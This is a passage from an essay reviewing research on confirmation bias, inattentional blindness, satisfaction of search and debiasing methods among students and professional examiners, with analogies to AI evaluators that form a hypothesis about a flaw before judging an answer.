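In a second study, O'Brien tested two remedies on people who had named a suspect. Asking them to explain why the suspect might be innocent reduced the bias, but asking them to name more suspects did not. The second result is a little surprising, since people usually weigh evidence better when someone names the alternative. It may be because a person can list other suspects without reconsidering the evidence against the first. By analogy, an evaluator might gain little from listing five more possible flaws in the museum answer and more from writing down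 why 18 × 100 ÷ 4 could be right. The Innocence Project (2017) lists O'Brien's remedy as a potential solution in a poster on tunnel vision in criminal cases, but warns that few studies have measured whether such remedies work.

The comparison with AI evaluators is imperfect because the police file is a harsher test of early guessing in two ways. O'Brien's participants named a suspect before they had seen half of the evidence, while an evaluator usually reads the whole answer before it guesses. The file also made the obvious suspect a poor guess, so naming a suspect early could not help participants as it might have if the obvious suspect had been the culprit.

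What people expect to be judged on can also bias how they read evidence. In O'Brien (2009), *A Recipe for Bias*, participants also reviewed a homicide file, but O'Brien varied what they expected her to assess. In both experiments, people who expected her to assess how persuasively they could argue for a suspect's guilt found the evidence against that suspect more compelling than other participants did. She connects this with earlier research on defensive bolstering, in which people who have already taken a position and must justify it hold on to it despite contrary evidence. Prosecutors work under this kind of pressure. A developer who rewarded an evaluator for convincing criticism would create a similar incentive, though the experiments did not test whether a model would respond to it as people do.

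### Missing the gorilla

Participants reading O'Brien's file were at least looking for suspects when they overlooked one. People can also miss something large and obvious because they are busy with something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in Our Midst*, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) showed people a short film of two teams passing basketballs, one in white and one in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. Of the 192 viewers in the main experiment, 46% did not notice.

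The gorilla was black, and 58% of viewers counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. Attention to one thing evidently spreads to things that look like it. If the same holds for evaluators, one that suspected the ticket sum might still notice the missing return fare, since both involve numbers, but be more likely to overlook a different kind of flaw, such as a misread question. This is only an analogy, because the viewers had no hypothesis about the passes they were counting.

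Boger, Most and Franconeri, in *Jurassic Mark*, found the same kind of blindness in people reading graphs. Viewers judged one set of points in a scatterplot while another set formed the outline of a dinosaur. When the plot stayed up for one second, 93% missed the dinosaur, and with two and a half seconds 61% did. In a comparison condition that gave viewers no reason to ignore those points, 25% and 11% missed it, so most of the blindness came from the task.

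Some of these viewers may not have missed the object entirely. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments in which people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when they had to choose where the unexpected object had been or what color it was. Trials with no unexpected object showed that people are generally reluctant to say they noticed something. In signal detection terms, part of the blindness is a strict criterion for reporting. This matters for finding a remedy, because a viewer who half-noticed something may report it if asked in the right way. It matters less to someone relying on an evaluator's report, because the report omits the flaw either way.

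Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, replaced the counting task with real hypotheses. They gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken in a day, split into a file for men and a file for women. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a gorilla waving. The researchers asked one group to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. They also asked this group whether it could conclude anything else from the data. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the dataset.

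According to the counts in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, 5 of the 19 students with a hypothesis found the gorilla (26%), compared with 9 of the 14 without one (64%). Yanai and Lercher wrote that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure, 4.8, is an odds ratio. Their success rate was about two and a half times as high.

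Students could answer all three questions without drawing a plot, and those with hypotheses very often did. They missed the gorilla because they skipped the step that would have revealed it, whereas viewers of the film looked at the gorilla and failed to see it. The researchers had invited the students to look for anything else, which resembles a common instruction to AI judges to check the listed points and then mention any other problems. Despite that invitation, students with hypotheses in this experiment still found the gorilla less often than those without.

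The sample is very small. Yanai and Lercher reported a one-sided P value of 0.034, and a two-sided version of the same test gives about 0.04. In the Bayesian Spectacles post, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalyzed the counts to see how much they favor an effect over no effect. The data were about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as if it makes no difference. When the effect was allowed to go either way, the data were only about three times as likely as under no effect. On the more favorable calculation, someone who began at even odds should end up about 86% confident that having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla. Wagenmakers and Gronau found the claim plausible but the evidence modest, and hoped for a larger experiment.

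Some students also dropped out. Yanai and Lercher's analysis of who gave up covers 44 students, 11 more than the gorilla result. Students with hypotheses had about twice the odds of giving up early or never starting, though this difference could easily be chance (P = 0.21). If the students who left differed from those who stayed, the comparison of how many in each group found the gorilla is off by an unknown amount. The group with hypotheses also had more work to do. A third group with three tasks unrelated to any hypothesis would have shown whether students missed the gorilla because of the hypotheses or because they were busier.

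Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object to the whole approach, arguing that no one explores data without some expectation and that a gorilla in a table of health data is of no more scientific interest than a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. They compare the gorilla studies to a magician's misdirection. Experimenters hide something, distract people with a task, and then reveal what they missed, although countless other things in any scene also go unnoticed. People would presumably have found the gorilla if the experimenters had asked them to look for something unusual.

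Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that they were not against hypotheses. They claimed that exploring a rich dataset with an open mind is often useful, either instead of testing a hypothesis or in addition to it. This position is more modest than their original title suggests, and the objection that everyone has some expectations does not refute it.

The point about relevance is stronger, but it applies less to evaluators than to scientists. The gorilla was outside the students' task, but an evaluator has to judge the whole answer, so its task includes finding flaws it didn't guess. This could make evaluators less likely than the students to miss things, because a broad instruction to find errors gives them a reason to keep looking. Missing a flaw also matters more than missing the gorilla, which changed nothing, because the coach fare in the museum answer changes the total by £200.

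### Students and made-up cases

Most of these participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or less. Such experiments can show that a bias can occur and, with random assignment, what causes it, but they are a poor basis for estimating how large the bias is in anyone else. In MITRE's study, a procedure designed to reduce confirmation bias worked only for participants without professional experience in analysis. A remedy that works for students may therefore do little for experts, or for language models, which differ from students even more.

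Researchers also design their cases to make a bias visible, usually by making the first guess wrong. Suppose that people who state a guess early reach the right answer 95% of the time when the guess is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, while people who hold off reach it 85% and 60% of the time on the same cases. An experiment that used only wrong first guesses would find that guessing early lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. But in a workload where 80% of first guesses are right, the early guessers would be more accurate overall, at 84% versus 80%. With these invented figures, guessing early improves accuracy whenever more than two-thirds of first guesses are right.

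## Studies of professional examiners who start with a suspicion

Professionals might avoid the mistakes students make, since they do the work every day and know the consequences of an error. Researchers have tested this in psychiatry, radiology, fingerprint comparison and software review. In most of these studies, the researchers told the examiners what to look for or what to expect. The psychiatrists most resembled a hypothesis-first evaluator, because they formed their own suspicion and then chose how to check it.

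### Psychiatrists and the first diagnosis

Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a short description of a 65-year-old man. He had arrived at a hospital after an apparent overdose of sleeping pills and was often close to tears. Each participant made a preliminary diagnosis of either severe depression or Alzheimer's disease. The correct diagnosis was Alzheimer's, but the researchers had written the description to suggest depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists chose depression.

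Participants then saw 12 short summaries of further information, six pointing to each disease, and could ask for the full text behind as many as they liked. The summaries were equally persuasive for both diseases, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression. Mendel and colleagues called a search confirmatory if it included at least one more item for the first diagnosis than against it. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

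| Search | Psychiatrists | Wrong at the end | Students | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | 10 | 7 (70%) | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Balanced | 32 | 15 (47%) | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Disconfirmatory | 33 | 9 (27%) | 23 | 6 (26%) |

Only ten of the psychiatrists (13%) searched in a confirmatory way, and the group as a whole read more items against their first diagnosis (4.6 on average) than for it (3.8). Those ten were wrong most often, but they made only 7 of the 31 final errors. If they had been wrong as often as the balanced group, there would have been about two fewer errors. The other 24 psychiatrists who ended up wrong had asked for at least as much evidence against depression as for it. Some had read too little, since people who read six items or fewer did worse, but others must have read good contrary evidence and still kept their diagnosis.

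That looks more like a problem of weighing evidence than of searching for it, and it may not be confirmation bias in the usual sense. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) separates confirmation bias from anchoring, in which a doctor gives too much weight to an early cue without necessarily seeking support for it. A psychiatrist who reads both sides evenly and still diagnoses depression fits the description of anchoring at least as well.

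The psychiatrists also chose how to search, so the table doesn't prove that confirmatory searching caused the errors. Those most convinced that the patient had depression may have both read less of the evidence against it and resisted what they did read. Every psychiatrist made a preliminary diagnosis, so we can't tell whether stating one did any harm. And since nearly every preliminary diagnosis was wrong, seeking contrary evidence could only help here. Mendel and colleagues note that it might lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

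The researchers supplied the items of information, which may have made the psychiatrists look more even-handed than they are. In *On the use of positive test strategies*, 83 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists wrote their own questions about two cases, much as an AI evaluator usually has to come up with its own checks. The clinicians wrote far more questions that would confirm their first impression than questions that would count against it, by about 1.6 standard deviations. But confirming questions can be sensible positive tests, and we can't tell from their number how many wrong diagnoses they caused.

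Confirmation bias was much rarer in a study of pathologists. In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, software detected it in only 0.7% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 10.7% for anchoring. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers defined each bias, so they are stronger evidence that the biases can be distinguished than that confirmation bias is unimportant.

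### When radiologists find one abnormality and miss another

Radiologists have worried since the 1960s that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss the next, an effect they call satisfaction of search. The effect begins with a finding rather than a suspicion, so it corresponds to an evaluator that has confirmed one flaw and may then overlook others. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research and describes the standard experiment. Radiologists read the same chest image with and without an artificial nodule, and researchers compare how well they detect a different, real abnormality each time.

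The term "satisfaction of search" comes from the original explanation, that radiologists feel satisfied after finding one abnormality and stop looking. The evidence for this is mixed. In an early test, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. In another experiment, eye-tracking showed they had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. But *Satisfaction of search* (2026), an experiment with a task similar to reading medical images, linked missed second targets to ending the search early. Adamo and colleagues discuss two other explanations. A first finding may prepare people to notice similar things, or it may use up attention and memory they need to find the second. They conclude that each explanation has some support but none accounts for all the results.

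The satisfaction-of-search effect has changed since the early studies. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule didn't change how accurately they told normal from abnormal (P = 0.93), but it made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities. This criterion shift is the opposite of growing suspicion, since it leads to more missed flaws and fewer false alarms. The radiologists took just as long in both conditions, so they had not simply cut the search short. Berbaum and colleagues also reanalyzed the early studies and found the same reluctance, along with a real loss of accuracy. They don't know why the loss disappeared, but they suggest that training and practice may have changed.

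The method of analysis may also inflate the effect in some reports. People tend to find the easier of two targets first. If researchers keep only the cases in which a person found the added target first, they throw out cases in which the other target was easy to see. The remaining cases are harder, so detection looks worse. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* describes a radiology paper that found no significant effect across all its cases before narrowing the analysis in this way. Adamo and colleagues compare methods on data from a laboratory search for letters. A corrected analysis reduced the effect from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations, which is still large.

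Giving examiners a correct suspicion doesn't remove the problem. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave radiologists computer prompts that marked the nodule. Even prompts that were always right did not counteract satisfaction of search, and the radiologists were, if anything, less willing to report other abnormalities than in earlier experiments without prompts (P = 0.052).

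### Looking for nodules

Other experiments test whether radiologists who have been told what to look for notice something else. In the best known, *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and, borrowing from Simons and Chabris's basketball film, placed a picture of a gorilla in the last set. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and that 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it. More than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too, so expertise did not appear to make the radiologists worse at noticing it.

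*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested radiologists with a medically important abnormality instead of a gorilla. Of 50 radiologists searching a scan for lung nodules, 33 (66%) failed to report a breast mass 9.1 cm across, and 15 (30%) failed to report swollen lymph nodes. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, when another 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

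This is strong evidence that a narrow search can miss a serious problem. It is weaker evidence against guessing first. As Hults and colleagues point out, the 30 radiologists had a list of what might be there, and it included breast masses, so they were not reading the scans with an open mind. They may have been helped by having the right suspicion among several.

Examiners seem to find more when they suspect the right thing. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists asked to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55 or 56 of the 60. Since every patient had a lesion, the study doesn't show how many false alarms these two would have raised on healthy brains. In another case from the same review, the suspicion was wrong, and 11 of 12 ophthalmologists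 asked to rule out a melanoma missed signs that a metal object was poisoning the eye with iron.

A narrow focus doesn't always make examiners miss problems elsewhere. In another experiment in the review, researchers told 18 radiologists that the abdominal scans they were reading came from liver donors, and told 19 others that theirs came from kidney donors. Both groups had to report anything of concern. They searched the donor organ more thoroughly, but found abnormalities there no more often than in the other organ. On average they found only 44% of the abnormalities. The researchers had chosen the focus, however, and because half of the eight scans contained something abnormal, the radiologists may have learned to expect problems anywhere.

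### Fingerprint examiners and the wrong man

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) used the case in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*. A colleague showed each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match in real casework about five years earlier, but described it as the mistaken Madrid match. One examiner still said the prints matched, three said they did not, and one could not decide.

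If a difference between the prints counts as the flaw, and the old verdicts were right, those three examiners raised false alarms. The researchers created the suspicion by citing an error that the whole profession knew about. Examiners also change their verdicts without such prompting. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each that they had judged before, half of them with misleading information, such as that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed 4 of 24 verdicts with the information and 2 of 24 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

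Some examiners become more cautious when given a suggestion. Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim (2009) asked fingerprint specialists to verify another examiner's conclusions, and told some of them that the examiner was a famous expert. The specialists who saw these conclusions gave fewer definite verdicts and made fewer errors than a control group. Laypeople given similar prompts tended to make mistakes by following them.

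*Cognitive Bias Research in Forensic Science* (2019), by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko, systematically reviews 29 studies, 11 of them on fingerprints. Information about the suspect or the crime affected the conclusions of practitioners and trainees in 9 of the 11 studies that tested it, and knowing an earlier examiner's decision affected them in all 4 that tested that. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but counting studies doesn't measure its size, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Some laboratories already control the order in which examiners see case information, a practice called sequential unmasking.

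These examiners may have been deferring to someone else, as an AI judge may when given an expert's note. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, medical residents also deferred, tending to accept a diagnosis that the researchers suggested.

### Software reviewers who look for one kind of fault

In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues (1994) found that software testers have a bias toward positive tests: they mostly try inputs that the program is supposed to accept and neglect those that it should reject. Greater expertise and fuller specifications reduced this bias but did not remove it. The testers behave as if their hypothesis were that the program works, so the bias makes them miss flaws, whereas an evaluator that guesses a flaw starts from the opposite hypothesis.

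People who review software documents for a particular kind of fault are a closer parallel. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tested 48 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected specifications, which set out what a program must do, for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. Some reviewers had only a general list of fault types, and some had a detailed checklist. In other teams, each member followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. Everyone had two hours. The documents contained 42 and 26 known faults, none of them planted.

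The scenario teams found 51% of the faults, compared with 35% for the other teams. Reviewers with a scenario were better at finding the faults it covered and no worse at finding the rest. This is the strongest evidence from research on people that starting with a suspicion doesn't necessarily blind reviewers to everything else, because the experiment compared how well both groups found faults outside the scenarios in the same documents.

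The result affects how many of the faults the guesses must cover for focusing to help. If a focused reviewer catches as many of the other faults as an unfocused one, any coverage is a gain. If the focused reviewer catches modestly fewer, the minimum coverage is still low. Suppose an unfocused reviewer catches 25% of all faults, while a focused one catches 50% of the assigned faults and 20% of the others. Focusing is then better once the assignment covers more than about 17% of the faults. The real scenarios together covered roughly half of the faults on the checklist.

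Porter and Votta (1998) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers. Teams using scenarios found 38% of the faults, and the other teams found 21%. The team results show that this 21% combines about 26% for unaided teams and about 16% for teams with a checklist. Scenarios therefore improved on unaided reading by about 12 percentage points, though this estimate rests on four scenario inspections by three teams. The study again found that scenarios help, but it reports total detection rates without separating the faults reviewers were assigned to look for from the others. It therefore doesn't retest the earlier finding that scenarios don't reduce detection of other faults.

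Other replications used students and had mixed results. *Further Experiences with Scenarios and Checklists*, by James Miller, Murray Wood and Marc Roper (1998), broadly supported the original result. Pierfrancesco Fusaro, Filippo Lanubile and Giuseppe Visaggio (1997) found no significant advantage for scenarios. Neither did Kristian Sandahl and colleagues (1998), who tested 24 undergraduates and thought the students' lack of skill might be the reason. These two results make the benefit less certain, but they don't show that scenarios do harm. A null result for all faults together is also ambiguous, because a gain on the assigned faults could cancel a loss on the others.

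The experiment has other limits as a model for an AI evaluator. The reviewers were told what to look for and did not have to guess. The overall scores are for teams whose members looked for different things, so a single evaluator would probably need several passes to match their coverage. "No worse" means that the researchers found no significant difference, so there could still have been a small loss. The researchers also counted only the real faults that reviewers found, so a scenario might produce many false alarms without lowering its score.

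### Why the trades differ

The radiologists who missed the breast mass and the reviewers who followed a scenario both had a narrow target, but only those radiologists seem to have missed flaws because of it. One likely reason is that their task was to mark nodules, and a breast mass is not a nodule. By contrast, every software reviewer had the full list of fault types, and the radiologists reading donors' scans had to report anything of concern.

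A broad task is probably not enough for an examiner to notice unsuspected flaws. The search also has to cover the places where those flaws are. Yanai and Lercher's students were free to report anything, but those with hypotheses often skipped the plot that showed the gorilla. To check whether a specification treats a piece of data consistently, a reviewer has to follow that data through a document of 24 or 31 pages, and may find other faults while doing so. A radiologist looking for lung nodules has little reason to study the area outside the chest wall, where the breast mass was. An evaluator that rereads only the suspected line would likewise tend to miss flaws elsewhere.

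The suspicions also took different forms. A scenario names a type of fault but leaves open whether it is present, while a preliminary diagnosis, or a report that a match was a famous mistake, already answers the question the examiner has to decide. In the museum example, "check the arithmetic" is close to a scenario. "The ticket sum is wrong" is closer to a diagnosis, so an evaluator that writes it should be at greater risk of a false alarm. No study here compared the two forms directly, so this explanation is a conjecture.

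The results may also differ because the groups had different detection rates to begin with. Unaided professional teams found only about a quarter of the software faults, so a scenario could not make them miss many more. Nearly all the radiologists with the broader list found the breast mass, so a narrower search could reduce detection much further. A strong AI evaluator that already catches most flaws on a plain reading may therefore miss more additional flaws when it narrows its attention than a weak one would.

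Experience does not consistently protect examiners from these errors. The less experienced psychiatrists searched for confirming evidence more often (confirmatory search had a correlation of −0.30 with years of practice), but experience did not predict which radiologists missed the breast mass.

All these comparisons are rough because the samples are small. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and a surprise such as the gorilla works only once per person, because anyone who has seen it will look for another one. If the examiners in each study were a random sample of their profession, 7 wrong psychiatrists out of 10 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 35% to 93%. The range is about 28% to 99% for 4 changed verdicts among 5 fingerprint examiners, and about 63% to 95% for 20 radiologists out of 24 missing the gorilla. The reassuring results are uncertain too. With only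 37 radiologists reading donors' scans, a moderate drop in detection outside the expected organ could easily have gone unnoticed.

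## Trials of methods for reducing the bias in people

Experience does not reliably protect examiners from confirmation bias, so psychologists have tried instructions, procedures and training. Most of the trials measure whether people give up a wrong idea, which is relevant to false alarms. Far fewer measure whether people notice something they hadn't thought of.

### Arguing against one's own answer

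The simplest method is to ask people why they might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave people general-knowledge questions with two answers to choose from, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People picked an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For a second set of questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Overconfidence, the gap between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8.

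In a second experiment with 200 people, some wrote one reason supporting the answer they had chosen, some wrote one reason against it, and some wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a contradicting reason made their stated probabilities match their real success rates significantly better. Writing one of each did not help significantly, and the contradicting reasons in that group often merely qualified the supporting ones. An evaluator told to list the evidence for and against its suspicion might therefore gain less than one told to list only the evidence against.

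This trial resembles a hypothesis-first evaluator more closely than most because the answers were people's own. It also gave first guesses a fair test, since about 63% of them were right. In the group that wrote a contradicting reason, overconfidence fell only modestly, from 7.4 points to 5.2, and the share of correct answers barely changed. An evaluator that must either report a flaw or stay silent would therefore benefit only if the drop in confidence changed its decision.

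Koriat and colleagues concluded that working harder does little good unless the effort goes into finding contradicting reasons. Trying to be fair seems to help just as little. In *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), students took part in a version of the 1979 capital punishment experiment. The researchers asked some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its result had gone against their side. Students told to be fair were about as biased as those given no extra instruction, but considering the opposite removed the bias.

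The other experiment in the paper used Snyder and Swann's interview task, in which the researchers supplied the hypothesis about someone's personality. Drawing attention to the opposite personality again worked better than asking people to be fair. One likely reason is that people who want to be fair already think they are, while the question about a reversed result gives them something specific to do.

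### A counterweight that can push too far

Considering the opposite also works on experts. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), an experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel to garages and dealerships and asked 60 car experts what it was worth. He first mentioned his own estimate, either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. Experts who heard the higher figure valued the car at 3,563 marks on average, and those who heard the lower one at 2,520, a gap of 1,043. When he also asked for arguments against his figure, the gap shrank to 347. In earlier studies, neither warning people about this anchoring effect nor offering prizes for accuracy had helped.

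The experts may have corrected a biased judgment, or the counterarguments may only have pushed their estimates the other way. A second experiment suggests that the counterarguments pushed the estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely two political events were, after showing them a high or a low figure that was described as random. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three that it wouldn't. The arguments moved the estimates in the direction argued for, whichever figure the students had seen, and didn't significantly change the figure's effect. On average, students who saw the high figure and argued against it gave lower estimates than those who saw the low figure and argued against that, but with about ten students in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

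Pushing a judgment in the opposite direction helps only if it was biased to begin with. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that people who correct for an influence that does not exist may make an accurate judgment worse. Suppose an evaluator suspects 100 lines, of which 60 contain errors, and reports 57 of those along with 20 of the 40 correct lines. After arguing against each suspicion, it reports 51 and 8, so it raises 12 fewer false alarms but misses 6 more errors. With these invented figures the trade looks worthwhile, but a trial in which every suspicion was false would measure only the drop in false alarms and not the additional missed errors.

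### Considering any plausible alternative

Considering an alternative can reduce the bias even if it isn't the exact opposite of the first idea. In *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people first explained why a particular outcome might happen, which makes that outcome seem more likely. Some then explained a second outcome. The researchers chose the first outcome, so the participants did not start from a suspicion of their own.

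Their third experiment used 115 baseball fans and a seven-team division. Fans who had explained how the Montreal Expos might win it put the chance at 69%, compared with 46% for fans who had explained nothing. Also explaining how the St. Louis Cardinals might win lowered the estimate for the Expos to 45%, and doing so for the Chicago Cubs lowered it to 51%. Explaining a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well, lowered it only to 64%. Considering an implausible alternative evidently does little to reduce the bias. For the museum evaluator, "the writer used a shortcut" is a plausible alternative to a multiplication error, but "the pound sign is a misprint" is not.

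In an earlier experiment, Hirt and Markman asked 307 students for the reasons behind each judgment. Students who had explained two possibilities were as likely to mention a third, which nobody had asked them about, as the two they had explained. This is a hint that the method might reduce missed flaws as well as false alarms, since a person who has taken one alternative seriously may think of others. But the students were considering rival accounts of the same facts, while an unanticipated flaw is often in a part of the answer that the evaluator has not examined.

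The second explanation also did no more than return estimates to the level of people who had explained nothing. If the same holds for evaluators, considering an alternative would make guessing first less harmful, but no better than an ordinary reading.

This method may have worked because people had to explain the alternative, whereas O'Brien's participants only named more suspects, which did not help. The wording of a question may also affect whether people think of alternatives. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, both medical professionals and undergraduates overlooked other causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause. "What could have produced this odd line?" may therefore be a better question than "Would a multiplication error produce this odd line?"

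### When asking for more arguments backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people to think of many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome was predictable all along. Participants listed either two or ten ways the event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who listed ten found the task difficult and became more biased.

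The explanation is that people judge by how hard a task feels as well as by what they come up with. Someone who struggles to find a seventh alternative concludes that there can't be many, and so that the actual outcome was nearly inevitable. Two follow-up experiments support this. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, listing 12 alternatives increased the bias unless people attributed the difficulty to their own ignorance of the subject. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who furrowed their brows while considering alternatives, which makes thinking feel harder, also rated the known outcome as more likely.

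However, among the car experts who heard the high figure, those who gave more arguments against it tended to make lower estimates. The two results are consistent if the problem comes from requiring a set number of arguments. The experts could stop when they ran out, and averaged fewer than three, while the people listing ten had to keep going. Asking for only one or two good reasons would be sensible. A language model may not experience difficulty as a person does, but it might still treat the weakness of its own tenth argument as a sign that the suspicion is sound.

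### Looking for two rules at once

The methods so far deal with how people weigh a guess. In *Strategies of Rule Discovery in an Inference Task* (1980), Ryan Tweney, Michael Doherty and colleagues instead changed what people tested. They first told people working on Wason's number task to try to disprove their guesses. This changed how people tested, but they found the rule no more often. In a later version, the researchers told people that every set of three numbers was either a DAX or a MED and that 2 4 6 was a DAX, and asked them to discover both rules. A DAX was any increasing set, as in Wason's task, and a MED was anything else. About 60% of people got the rule right on their first try, compared with about 20% in the usual version. Later researchers have repeatedly found a similar advantage.

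The numbers and the hidden rule were the same, but a second name helps a lot because it leads people to form a guess about the sets that their first rule excludes. Someone who thinks that a DAX goes up by twos will probably guess that a MED is any set that doesn't. To check that guess, they try 2 6 8 and expect to hear "MED". This is still a positive test, but they hear "DAX" instead, which shows that their first rule was too narrow.

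This makes the two-rule task the most promising of these methods for catching missed flaws. An evaluator could list the steps it thinks are wrong and the steps it thinks are sound, then test both lists. In the museum example, the coach fare would be listed as sound, and checking it against the question would expose the error. However, people in the number task received true feedback on every test, while an evaluator has to rely on its own checks and will confirm that the coach fare is sound if it checks carelessly.

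In the experiment in *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, people tried to discover rules governing sequences of playing cards. Those told only to come up with several hypotheses made confirming plays as often as people given no strategy. People discovered significantly more rules when they were told to form several hypotheses and try to disprove them, or when they worked with a partner whose job was to disprove their ideas. Researchers have since tried several of these methods on language models.

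### Comparing hypotheses in a table

Scientists and intelligence agencies have long recommended comparing hypotheses side by side. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe one version, strong inference, in which a researcher thinks of plausible alternatives and gathers data that can distinguish between them. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed a procedure for analysts called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks, row by row, whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

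For the museum answer, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Only the ticket sum is wrong | Only the coach fare is wrong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket line has an unexplained 100 and 4 | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 18 × 100 ÷ 4 and 18 × 25 both come to 450 | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The coach costs £200 each way, and the answer adds £200 once | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
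| Items against | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first row fits every hypothesis, so the odd notation that prompted the suspicion no longer counts for much. The coach fare is the leading hypothesis because nothing contradicts it.

Analysis of competing hypotheses has done poorly in trials. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami reported that analysts who used the method judged the usefulness of information better than analysts who did not, but their conclusions were slightly less accurate. The two papers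 come from overlapping teams and use similar tasks, so they are not fully independent.

Other teams have not had much more success with the method. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario. The MITRE study also used it, and found that it helped only people without professional experience in analysis. In most of these trials, the researchers gave participants the hypotheses to compare.

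The museum table suggests some reasons why the method might fail. It records only whether evidence fits a hypothesis, not how well, so it leaves out the likelihood ratio. The person who fills in the cells can also be biased, and may mark the strange notation as inconsistent with a sound answer. The third row exists only because someone compared the coach fare with the question, and without that comparison the table would show no flaw.

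Mandel and colleagues did reduce the average error, by 61%, when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but it would not correct a suspicion that everyone shared.

### Controlling what people see, and when

Another approach is to withhold a biasing suspicion from people until they have recorded what they see. Sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories works this way, and Itiel Dror, William Thompson and colleagues (2015) set out a version called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then compares the two, and may revise the original notes only within limits.

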